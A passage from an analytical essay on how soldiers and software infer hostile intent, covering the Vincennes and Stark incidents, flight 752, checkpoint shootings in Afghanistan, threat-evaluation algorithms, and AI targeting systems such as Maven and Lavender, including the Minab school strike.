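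- **10:21.** Rogers told his superiors that he intended to fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. The ship was turning hard at high speed after one of its guns jammed.
- **10:22.** The aircraft came within 20 miles, and Rogers held fire while the warnings continued.
- **10:23.** A sailor reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship.
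- **10:24.** Rogers authorised the launch, and the ship fired two missiles. They hit the airliner about 8 miles away at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people aboard.

The ship's recordings show that the airliner had climbed steadily since take-off, inside its assigned air corridor. Aegis had measured this correctly, but the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. An operator had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A later explanation for the false reports is that the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to another aircraft, which was descending. Rogers may then have asked about one aircraft and been told about the other. The inquiry did not establish that this happened.

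Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He suggested that stress and a fixation on the expected attack had led sailors to distort the data without realising it. Once they believed the aircraft was an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a battle. The report was less open about the ship's position. Admiral William Crowe, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when the airliner was shot down, acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

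The ship's crew took the aircraft's failure to answer their warnings as a sign of hostile intent, but even an innocent airliner would very probably not have answered. The ship broadcast seven warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. It broadcast three more on the civilian emergency frequency, but the pilots could easily have failed to realise that these were meant for them.

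Labelling the aircraft an "F-14" probably did the most damage. It left nearly 300 people out of *W* in the threshold, which removed most of the reason to hesitate. The officer who suggested it was a commercial flight gave the most important information in the room, and that information needed much more of a response than a raised hand.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, less than 20 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. The ship's captain, David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was not a threat because it was not heading for his ship, its radar was silent, and he doubted that an F-14 could do a warship much harm. Carlson had less at stake, since he was neither in the aircraft's path nor in a gun battle. But he reached a better judgement with less advanced equipment, partly because he thought about what an F-14 could do.

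### USS Stark and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Rogers had good reason to fear waiting too long. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet approached the American frigate Stark in the Gulf. An American radar plane had been following the jet for about an hour and had passed its track to the ship. Iraqi pilots often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and American crews had grown used to them. The jet turned towards the Stark and fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The ship's crew were still asking the pilot to identify himself at about the time he launched them, and they did not fire. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

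The Navy's inquiry found that the rules of engagement had allowed the captain, Glenn Brindel, to defend his ship before it was hit. Brindel lost his command. The Navy then put more emphasis on acting early, and the Vincennes shot down flight 655 less than fourteen months after the attack on Brindel's ship, the Stark.

Iraq said that its pilot had mistaken the Stark for an Iranian ship. If so, he meant to attack the ship on his radar without wishing to attack Americans. The Stark's crew needed to worry only about his intent to attack the ship. The attack also shows the limits of judging intent from a country's politics, since Iraq was not then an enemy of the United States.

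The case of flight 752 is closer to that of the Vincennes. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were on alert for retaliation. A few hours later, a Ukrainian airliner took off from Tehran, about an hour late. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, a mobile missile battery near the airport had not been realigned after moving. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so the airliner, which was flying away from the airport, appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator took it for a cruise missile, could not get a message through to a command centre and fired without permission. Two missiles about half a minute apart brought the aircraft down, and all 176 people aboard died.

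A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence of a plan to shoot down an airliner, but it held Iran's authorities responsible for leaving the airspace open and for poor control of their weapons. That emphasis seems right, because an operator with a false bearing and seconds to decide had little chance of judging correctly, whereas closing the airport for the night would have kept the airliner on the ground.

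The crews had to decide without knowing the outcomes that now suggest the Stark should have fired sooner and the other two crews later. A lower threshold for firing might have saved the Stark, but it would have made the other two disasters more likely. To avoid both kinds of mistake, crews need evidence that separates attackers from everyone else. The Vincennes crew had this evidence on a small screen, but the Iranian battery's crew did not have it.

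### Civilian deaths in Afghanistan

Soldiers in Afghanistan had to judge every day whether someone was about to attack, usually a person on foot or in a car. Two related studies examined these judgements. The Harvard clinic interviewed about 50 people, including military lawyers, journalists and American soldiers who had deployed to Afghanistan or Iraq between 2001 and 2011. It also analysed military rules and United Nations casualty figures. Gaston used 75 interviews, mostly with soldiers and lawyers from the four armies, and found many of the interviewees through earlier ones. The studies are not independent, because 29 of Gaston's interviews came from the Harvard project. Both also quote an investigator, very probably the same person, who called hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties.

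The UN attributed 2,931 civilian deaths between 2008 and 2013 to the Afghan government, the United States and their allies. Three kinds of operation that often involve judging hostile intent accounted for 2,050 of them, or about 70%. Air strikes killed 1,513 people, searches and night raids at least 332, and incidents at checkpoints and around convoys 205. The Taliban and other insurgents killed more civilians than all these forces together.

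The figure of 2,050 does not show how many people died because someone misjudged their intent, since some were bystanders and some of the air strikes were planned attacks. The Harvard clinic acknowledges that no public count of such deaths exists. The American military's own research better supports the link between misjudged intent and civilian casualties. A 2013 Pentagon study found that mistaking civilians for the enemy was the main cause of civilian casualties, and that this often came from misreading their intent. An Army handbook reported that the vast majority of civilian casualties occurred when troops were acting in self-defence.

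American troops at checkpoints learned a sequence for dealing with an approaching car: shout, dazzle the driver with a light, show a weapon, reassess, and then shoot. Each warning gave the driver another chance to show they were harmless. One Army lawyer said that if the car kept coming, soldiers could presume the driver had understood the warnings and was deliberately ignoring them. But soldiers described drivers who had bad brakes, loud radios or no glasses, and one who was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. An officer estimated that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention". The troops made the same error as the crew of the Vincennes. Few cars carried bombs, so most alarms were bound to be false, as in the base-rate example, where enemy aircraft were rare.

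Other signs were just as ambiguous. A man digging by a road could be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch. American troops killed four women cutting grass on a hilltop because a platoon commander mistook their sickles for weapons. In night raids, soldiers shot people for running away, though running is a natural response to armed strangers breaking into a house. Aircrews found intent even harder to judge because they were watching from hundreds of metres up.

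Gaston found that American troops fired sooner and with more force than the Europeans. The broader American rules are one plausible cause. But American soldiers also often served for 12 to 18 months in places with heavy fighting, while many Europeans stayed for four to six months. The Americans also had better access to intercepted phone and radio calls, so they could sometimes confirm a threat that German soldiers could only suspect. Interviewees could describe these differences but not separate their effects.

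From 2008, a series of American commanders issued directives restricting air strikes, night raids and the use of force at checkpoints, and these seem to have helped. Deaths from air strikes fell from 552 in 2008 to 118 in 2013, which the UN partly credited to the directives. However, the number of operations also fell towards the end of that period, which would have reduced deaths anyway.

### What narrower rules cost soldiers

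Many European soldiers thought the restrictions went too far. One British soldier told Gaston that narrow rules meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Another described three men walking in front of his position with a rifle, a radio and a mortar. His unit asked for permission to fire and did not get it, although other British troops were exposed nearby. A German soldier watched armed Taliban fighters move into firing positions and was also denied permission. The rules allowed soldiers to fire only when an attack was imminent, and by then the fighters would have had the advantage.

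The Taliban also learned the rules. Soldiers reported that fighters would shoot at them and then drop their weapons, knowing that many NATO troops were not allowed to fire at an unarmed man. A clear rule protects civilians by letting them predict what will get them shot, but attackers can use the same knowledge to avoid return fire.

Strict limits on offensive force, written to prevent civilian deaths, could also lead commanders to stretch the idea of self-defence. In September 2009, a German colonel in Kunduz ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers that were stuck in mud. He classed them as an immediate threat to troops. A commander who served there soon afterwards told Gaston that reporting such a threat was the only way to get an air strike under the rules at the time. The rules had arguably encouraged the colonel to report a danger that did not exist. The strike killed an estimated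 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians who had come to collect fuel.

Not every soldier objected. One British commander said the limits "didn't stop people from protecting themselves", and some of the Europeans worried more about killing a child or an off-duty policeman than about not being free to shoot. Neither study measured whether the restrictions increased soldiers' deaths. Comparing British casualties before and after 2007 would not answer the question, because several soldiers remembered the heaviest fighting coming after the rules had tightened.

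Experience could help soldiers protect civilians without accepting more danger themselves. American troops in Iraq at first tended to treat anyone digging at night as a bomber, and one commander recalled that "just having a shovel was enough". They later learned that farmers dug at night to avoid the heat. A military lawyer estimated in 2012 that perhaps a third of soldiers would once have seen a man digging beside a road at night as hostile, and that by then none would. Soldiers could still fire if they had good evidence that the man was burying a bomb.

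## Algorithms built to infer intent

Soldiers in Iraq learned from experience that a man digging at night was more likely to be a farmer than a bomber. Engineers have tried to build similar knowledge into software that tracks aircraft. Air-defence systems have long ranked approaching aircraft by apparent threat, and researchers now train neural networks to label a flight as an attack, a retreat or a feint. The networks often score above 90% in published tests, but most of these tests use simulated flights, and the labels usually come from rules or from experts, who can't know what a real pilot intended.

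### Ranking aircraft by threat

An air-defence crew may be watching dozens of tracks and have time to deal with only a few. Threat-evaluation software scores each track and ranks them from highest to lowest. Its inputs usually include the aircraft's distance, speed, height and heading, any radar signals it is transmitting, its IFF reply, and whether it is in a civilian air lane.

The software also calculates the closest point of approach, which is how near the aircraft will come to the ship if it holds its course. An aircraft 40 km from a ship, flying at 250 metres a second on a heading 10 degrees to one side of it, will pass about 7 km away (40 × sin 10°) in just over two and a half minutes. At 30 degrees, it would pass 20 km away. A close pass suggests an interest in the ship, but an airliner whose route crosses the ship's position will also pass close.

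Ground-based air defences often protect several places at once. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* describes software that scores the threat each aircraft poses to each place it might attack, then uses the scores to help assign weapons.

The simplest way to combine the inputs is to give each a weight and add them up. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) sets its weights by having experts compare factors two at a time. In its simulated raid on an airfield, a nearby cargo aircraft with intent to attack ranks above a distant Su-27 fighter. That ranking seems sensible, but the system takes intent as an input, so somebody has to judge intent first. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) computes separate indices for intent and capability, much like Singer's formula,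 and adds a measure of proximity.

A ranking helps a crew decide where to look first. It is much less useful for deciding whether to fire, because some aircraft always ranks highest, even when all of them are harmless.

### Updating the probability of an attack

A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how likely an attack is. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, built a system that can estimate this from imperfect observations. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked questions, such as whether an aircraft is attacking and whether its radar is on, with probabilities attached to the links. The software starts with a prior, which is the probability of an attack before any evidence is available, and revises it as observations arrive.

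Suppose that 1 in 100 aircraft approaching a ship is attacking. Suppose also that 90% of attackers, and 10% of other aircraft, fly a course that will bring them within 2 km. If the crew see an aircraft on such a course, the probability of an attack becomes:

P(attack | course) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

So the probability of an attack rises from 1% to about 8%. The crew can then use 8% as the starting point for the next piece of evidence. In the table below, 95% of attackers and 50% of others ignore radio warnings, and 60% of attackers and 1% of others switch on a radar that guides missiles. All these figures are invented.

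| Evidence so far | Attacks are 1 in 100 | Attacks are 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| Course passes within 2 km | 8% | 50% |
| Pilot also ignores warnings | 15% | 66% |
| Pilot also switches on a missile-guidance radar | 91% | 99% |

Silence raises the probability only a little here, because half of the harmless pilots are silent too. The radar raises it a great deal, because harmless pilots almost never switch one on. The result also depends on the starting figure. After the same course and silence, the probability is 15% in quiet waters and 66% in dangerous ones. No sensor on the ship can measure how dangerous the waters are, so the starting figure has to come from intelligence or from somebody's judgement.

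The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent once intent is known, even though some, such as "flying towards the ship" and "getting closer", are not. A Bayesian network can link such cues, but someone still has to supply the extra probabilities.

Experts may not have good figures to supply. In *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues used belief functions, which let the software leave some belief unassigned when there is little evidence. An expert who has no idea whether an aircraft is hostile doesn't have to enter 50%. An Australian defence report, *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, tried the same algorithm for naval warfare and proposed that crews consider the software's ranking alongside their own.

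### Neural networks that label flights

Research on "tactical intention recognition", much of it from Chinese universities, mostly involves training neural networks on short sequences of flight data. *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (Teng, Song and colleagues, 2021) used 12 snapshots taken half a second apart. Each contained 16 measurements, including the heights and speeds of both aircraft, the distance between them and whether the enemy's radar was on. The network processes the snapshots in sequence, keeping a running summary of them, then gives a probability for each of seven labels, such as attack, feint and retreat. The software reports the most likely label. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the network to reduce its errors.

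More recent studies report higher accuracy. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty*, trained a similar network on drone flights and tested it with part of the data missing. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, estimated the type of aircraft with three classifiers, two of them neural networks, then used a decision tree to judge its intent. Bayizere (2026), in *DroneShield-AI*, trained a network to separate harmless drones from dangerous ones.

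| Study | Data | Labels | Accuracy | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | 16,000 samples | Attack, retreat, electronic interference, surveillance, reconnaissance, feint | 98% | 73% with half the data missing, 46% with 70% missing |
| Bhutia and colleagues | 4,000 simulated flights | Hostile, suspicious, non-hostile | 93% | 75% with heavy random noise |
| Bayizere | Simulated drone flights | Six, from civilian delivery to attack | 95% | A very simple program scored 90% |

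Other studies report similar figures. *A BiLSTM+Attention Method* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 97% for air combat between two pairs of aircraft. Such percentages are hard to compare because teams tend to build their own data, and Bhutia and colleagues found no public benchmark.

The simple program in Bayizere's study used only eight summary statistics from each flight, so its score of 90% suggests that the simulated behaviours were easy to tell apart. The neural network scored five points higher, and its advantage grew considerably when Bayizere made the observations noisier, which is useful because radar data are often noisy. Bayizere compared the simulated harmless flights with 600 real aircraft tracks, but did not check the simulated attacks against real ones.

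Combining answers over time did not make Bhutia and colleagues' system more accurate. A decision tree that judged each second of flight separately scored 93% on its own. When the researchers combined its answers over time with a standard rule, accuracy fell to 85%, because old evidence outweighed new evidence after an aircraft changed its behaviour. Their own rule discards the old evidence when the two conflict too much, which brought accuracy back to 93% and increased confidence in the correct answers.

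### What the labels record

In Bhutia and colleagues' data, an aircraft is "attacking" if it points at the observer's aircraft and gets closer, with an extra condition when it approaches from behind. An attacking fighter is labelled "hostile", while an attacking airliner or a fighter that isn't attacking is labelled "suspicious". The decision tree's inputs are an estimate of the aircraft's type and the share of each second for which the aircraft met these same conditions. The simulated pilots had no purpose for the software to discover, so the 93% mostly measures how well it reproduces the researchers' labelling rule.

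The rule can also mislead. In one example, a simulated fighter turns away and its label changes from "hostile" to "suspicious", but a real pilot might turn away to come round for another attack. The simulated airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres a second, less than half an airliner's usual cruising speed. The simulated bombers have the same speed range, which makes the two harder to tell apart than they might be in practice.

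Teng and colleagues also used a computer to label their simulated flights by rule, and experts corrected the ambiguous ones. Niu and colleagues say their labels encode decision-makers' experience. These labels therefore record what experts call each manoeuvre. Software that applies them quickly and consistently could help a tired crew, but "attack" on the screen would mean only that an aircraft is flying the way experts expect an attacker to fly.

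Feints show the difference most clearly. Niu and colleagues define a feint as a simulated attack meant to deceive the enemy, and their network identified feints about as well as attacks, at roughly 98%. It could do this only if the feints in the data differed measurably from the attacks, and a skilled pilot would try to remove those differences. Teng and colleagues' network did confuse some feints with attacks, which is probably closer to what would happen in combat.

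Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) accept in *Cue-Grounded Flight-Intent Understanding from Cinematic Air-Combat Scenes* that motion alone cannot reveal a pilot's purpose. They collected 3,958 clips from Chinese films and television programmes and trained a model on 3,166 of them so that it could also use dialogue, alarms and the view inside the cockpit. The model chose the correct category out of 26 90% of the time. Film has an advantage because a scriptwriter has decided what each character wants. But many of the categories name activities, such as handling an emergency, rather than intentions, and a ship's crew cannot normally listen inside an enemy cockpit.

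### Inverse planning

Another approach needs no labelled attacks. Inverse planning asks which goal would make the observed actions sensible. The programmer lists some possible goals and gives the software a model of how a pilot with each goal would probably fly, given the costs in fuel, time and danger. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the flight to the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

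Suppose an aircraft could fly straight past a ship or take a longer, lower route behind an island, where the ship's radar can't detect it. The pilot takes the low route. The longer route makes little sense for someone flying to an airport, but a good deal for someone who wants to get close unseen. Again with invented figures:

| Possible goal | Probability before | Chance of choosing the low route | Probability after |
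|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an airport | 90% | 10% | 53% |
| Photograph the ship | 9% | 80% | 42% |
| Attack the ship | 1% | 80% | 5% |

The low route makes an attack about five times as likely as before. But photographing the ship is still nine times as likely as attacking it, because the route suits both goals. To tell the two apart, the crew need to see an action that a photographer would have no reason to take.

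A crew may be able to distinguish a harmless pilot from an attacker by ordering the pilot to turn away before coming within a certain distance. A harmless pilot who hears and understands the order has good reason to obey, while an attacker who obeys gives up the attack, at least for the moment. Inverse planning could help the crew choose the order that would best distinguish between the remaining explanations for the pilot's behaviour.

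The method depends on a good model of the pilot. A lost pilot may fly a route that fits none of the listed goals. The Iraqi pilot who hit the USS Stark may have thought it was an Iranian ship, so a model that assumed he knew the ship's identity would have made an attack look very unlikely. A deceptive pilot will fly a route that fits a harmless goal for as long as possible. Programmers can include deception as a possible plan, but then almost any harmless-looking flight becomes slightly suspicious.

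### The case against machine inference

Deception is a problem for every method above, because an enemy who learns which cues the software uses can avoid them. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model deceptive behaviour. Their noise tests do not show how well their method would handle it, because the errors in those tests are random, whereas a deceiver would distort the measurements to produce the wrong answer.

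Real attacks are also rare, which makes them hard to learn from. Some researchers therefore use artificial data. *IH-TCGAN*, for example, uses a network to generate intention-recognition samples. But *A novel air target intention recognition method* warns that accuracy can fall when the test data differ from the training data, and real combat is likely to differ from a simulation.

As in identification, most alarms can be false when real attacks are rare. Attacks made up 16% of the samples in Niu and colleagues' test, and the published figures imply that the network caught about 501 of 512 attacks and wrongly flagged about 12 of the 2,688 other samples. If attacks were as rare as enemy objects in the 2003 Iraq war, with one for every 4,000 friendly objects, the same error rates would mean that only about one alarm in 19 was real. The share could be even lower, because the network would have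 to give a passing airliner one of its six labels, none of which is for airliners.

Identical behaviour can also have different purposes. Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *A Framework and Method for Intention Recognition to Counter Drones*, give the example of drones near an electricity substation, which may be inspecting power lines, spraying, surveying or taking photographs for fun. If two purposes produce the same data, even a better network would need other evidence, such as a flight permit or a call to the operator, to tell them apart.

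The pilot may also not have decided yet. Teng and colleagues predicted a label half a second early with 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 70% a full second early. Bayizere's simulated attack flights became distinctive only in the last five to eight seconds of a 30-second window. If a pilot is waiting for an order, the decision may be made at a headquarters hundreds of miles away, and software can at most estimate how likely the order is.

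Peter Layton makes a broader objection in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He argues that AI has no will of its own and "arguably cannot understand human will", and worries that armed forces using it will favour whatever they can count. The worry is reasonable. A program may give heading and speed a lot of weight because a radar supplies them every second, and leave out a diplomatic message that arrived that morning.

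### People also work from outward signs

But people can't observe a pilot's intent directly either. The Vincennes crew inferred it from the aircraft's course, its silence and a mistaken report that it was descending, and soldiers in Afghanistan inferred intent from a shovel or a car's speed. People also have trouble with deception, ambiguity and undecided pilots. There is some evidence that they use a form of inverse planning. In experiments published in 2009, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animated figures moving around obstacles and asked where the figures were going. A model based on inverse planning closely matched the participants' answers.

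Software doesn't need to understand will in Layton's sense to give a useful probability. It could also avoid some human mistakes. A program connected to the Vincennes's radar would have had the correct altitudes for flight 655 and would not have misread them as a descent because of an expectation. It could still have made a serious error if someone had entered the aircraft as an F-14.

People's main advantage is that they can use knowledge nobody thought to enter into the system. A sailor may remember that a flight is late, or that yesterday's jet flew the same path and went home. AI language models might narrow this gap. *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) proposes using teams of AI agents to build "cognitive digital twins", computer models of how adversaries think. The aim is to anticipate and prevent hostile intent before an attack, with people still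 reviewing important decisions. The essay gives no test results, so it doesn't show that such a model would predict better than an experienced analyst.

### A comparison that could settle it

Bhutia et al. and Teng et al. compared their systems only with other software. A fair comparison with people would need flights whose purpose is known for certain. An air force could arrange this by giving its own pilots sealed orders before an exercise. Some would attack, some would feint, some would photograph the ship and many would just fly past. Others would take off before their purpose had been decided and receive their orders by radio on the way.

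Experienced crews and the software would get the same information at the same moments, including any intelligence reports and radio calls, and each would estimate the probability of attack. The organisers would check whether about 20% of the aircraft rated at 20% turned out to be attacking, and how early the crews and the software could each separate the attackers from the rest. They would also count how many people would have died if each had fired whenever its estimate passed the threshold for that situation. Then the pilots would study the results and try again to fool both the crews and the software.

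To be 95% confident that the software's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need the exercise to include about 3,000 harmless flights with no false alarms. Few armed forces could afford that many real sorties, but pilots could fly most of them in linked simulators. If the software still gave better probabilities than the crews after the pilots had practised deceiving it, its lack of human understanding would be a weak reason to ignore it. If it did well only when the pilots flew predictably, crews would have good reason to distrust it in the cases where they most need help.

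## Decision-support systems and the person who approves a strike

In open war, staff planning an air campaign have less need to judge intent. They mostly need to know whether a building, vehicle or person is a lawful target. Decision-support systems find such targets and prepare them for attack much faster than people can. A person still approves the strike, but by then software and other people have answered most of the questions the approver might ask. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab that American databases still listed as a military site.

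### How a target moves through Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Its main product is now Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract that would extend the system to thousands of users at five American commands. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The Pentagon doesn't publish the full workflow, so the example below follows press accounts and public American targeting doctrine, with invented figures.

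Suppose a satellite photographs a lorry beside a warehouse, and the lorry may be carrying a missile launcher. The decision-support software first combines its records on the area, such as images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and informants' reports. To do this, it must work out which records concern the same object. It might attach a radio signal to the lorry when the signal came from a car 300 metres away. An officer sees one symbol on a map. They can open the records behind it and check their dates, but they are unlikely to notice a report about the lorry that the software has attached to something else.

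An image-recognition model then outlines the lorry and gives it a score of 0.82 for "missile launcher". If the map shows only objects scoring above 0.70, the officer can look at this picture and disagree with the model, but will never see a launcher that scored 0.65. The score can be treated as a probability only if somebody has checked that about 82% of objects with that score are launchers. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article on the website of Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), says Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg had published the same figures by early 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the current version performs.

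Next, an analyst or the software nominates the lorry as a target. Albergotti reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents. The ranking depends on priorities that someone entered earlier, which might place launchers above radar stations. An officer can change the order and can read the original documents in case a summary left out something important.

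Buildings usually go through a slower process. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets in Iran that staff have compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. According to Albergotti, reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel. A person may have made the most important identification of a building on this list years before the strike.

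Once the lorry is a target, the software compares the available aircraft and missiles by range, fuel and warhead, and recommends one. Staff can ask whether a smaller warhead or a strike at night would endanger fewer people. They check the location against a list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, and estimate how many civilians the blast would kill. A lawyer considers whether the target is military and whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain.

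These checks can fail together because they all start from the target's label. If the database lists the warehouse as military, the estimate counts civilians living nearby but assumes the people inside are soldiers. A school mislabelled as military could therefore pass with an estimate of zero civilian casualties, and a list of protected sites won't flag the school if nobody has added it.

The officer who approves the strike gets a short summary of all this work:

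| On the screen | What might lie behind it |
|---|---|
| Missile launcher, 0.82 | One image, with a shadow across the lorry |
| Warehouse, military | A database entry that nobody has checked for eight years |
| Three sources agree | Two reports that both copied the third |
| Expected civilian deaths: 0 | An assumption that the warehouse entry is right |

The officer can refuse, or ask for a new photograph. But nothing on this screen gives them a reason to.

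### Lavender and Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist at the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, who interviewed unnamed intelligence officers. The officers described two systems the army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender recommends people.

The Israeli army has been fairly open about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software could produce 100 in a day. In a statement that November, the army said it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a human analyst's identification. That goal is sensible if the analyst works independently, but if the analyst sees the recommendation first, a complete match could mean only that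 the analyst is accepting recommendations without checking them.

Six sources told Abraham for his April 2024 article that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people, though the total changed with the score the army required. The head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit suggested in a book that such a system could use clues such as frequent changes of phone or address. The war drove most of Gaza's people from their homes, which makes these clues poor evidence of membership.

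The sources said staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would have had only a loose connection to the armed groups, or none. Nobody has published the sample. One source said the training data had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, and staff who used the same loose definition in their check would have marked such workers as correct.

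Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no female fighters. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civil defence worker. The sources also said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter.

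The army denied much of this. It told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that it weighed civilian harm for each strike. The army has released nothing that would let outsiders tell whether Lavender is a database that combines sources or a model that scores people. The allegations are detailed and come from several people, but they rest on anonymous officers and one team of reporters.

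A Lavender score estimates a person's status, meaning whether they belong to an armed group, and armies may generally attack an enemy group's fighters on that basis alone. Even a perfectly accurate score would not show that the person meant to attack. A man with a high score may be asleep at home, where Abraham's sources said the army often bombed people. Unlike a driver approaching a checkpoint, who can at least stop the car, a man who doesn't know he has a score has no way to clear himself.

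### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. Just Security reports that three strikes hit the compound, and that the second hit a prayer room where the head teacher had moved pupils after the first. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a lower count of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

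The American government has published no findings. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon still had not released one in late November, O'Connor reports. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

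Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September, drawing on officials involved in the investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarise it. Erfan's headline goes further than the findings, in which reliance on AI is one of several causes. Satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and none of the remaining staff reviewed the site.

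Intelligence officers should have caught the old entry. They are expected to check old targeting data against newer imagery, according to the New York Times report in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A United Nations mission later found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

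### What part the software played

Reports differ on whether Maven chose the school. Albergotti's sources, mostly former officials, said in March that the compound had probably come from the old list, which people had compiled. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be right, because Maven could have drawn on the old list and recommended the site from it.

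Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) says that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither report shows that Claude was involved in choosing the school.

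The accounts also conflict over whether the software gave a warning. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or contradictory intelligence, but it did not flag the school. CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says they did so out of "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets.

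These accounts may describe different programs, or different kinds of warning. Software can flag an old entry much more easily than one that contradicts a photograph. The two accounts imply different fixes. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff relied on a check that didn't exist, and better software would help. If CNN's sources are right, commanders ignored an alert to look again, and they could ignore an additional one too.

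Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. It has since given Maven a function that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission, which seems too strong, since a company can add a safeguard after an accident that its product didn't cause. But the new function suggests that the check was feasible. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

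Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a close comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. He is probably right that more checking by software would have helped. Reviewers normally asked for the image comparison only after noticing something odd, but they had little chance of noticing anything odd without it. Running the comparison automatically on every old entry would avoid this problem.

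### How many minutes each target gets

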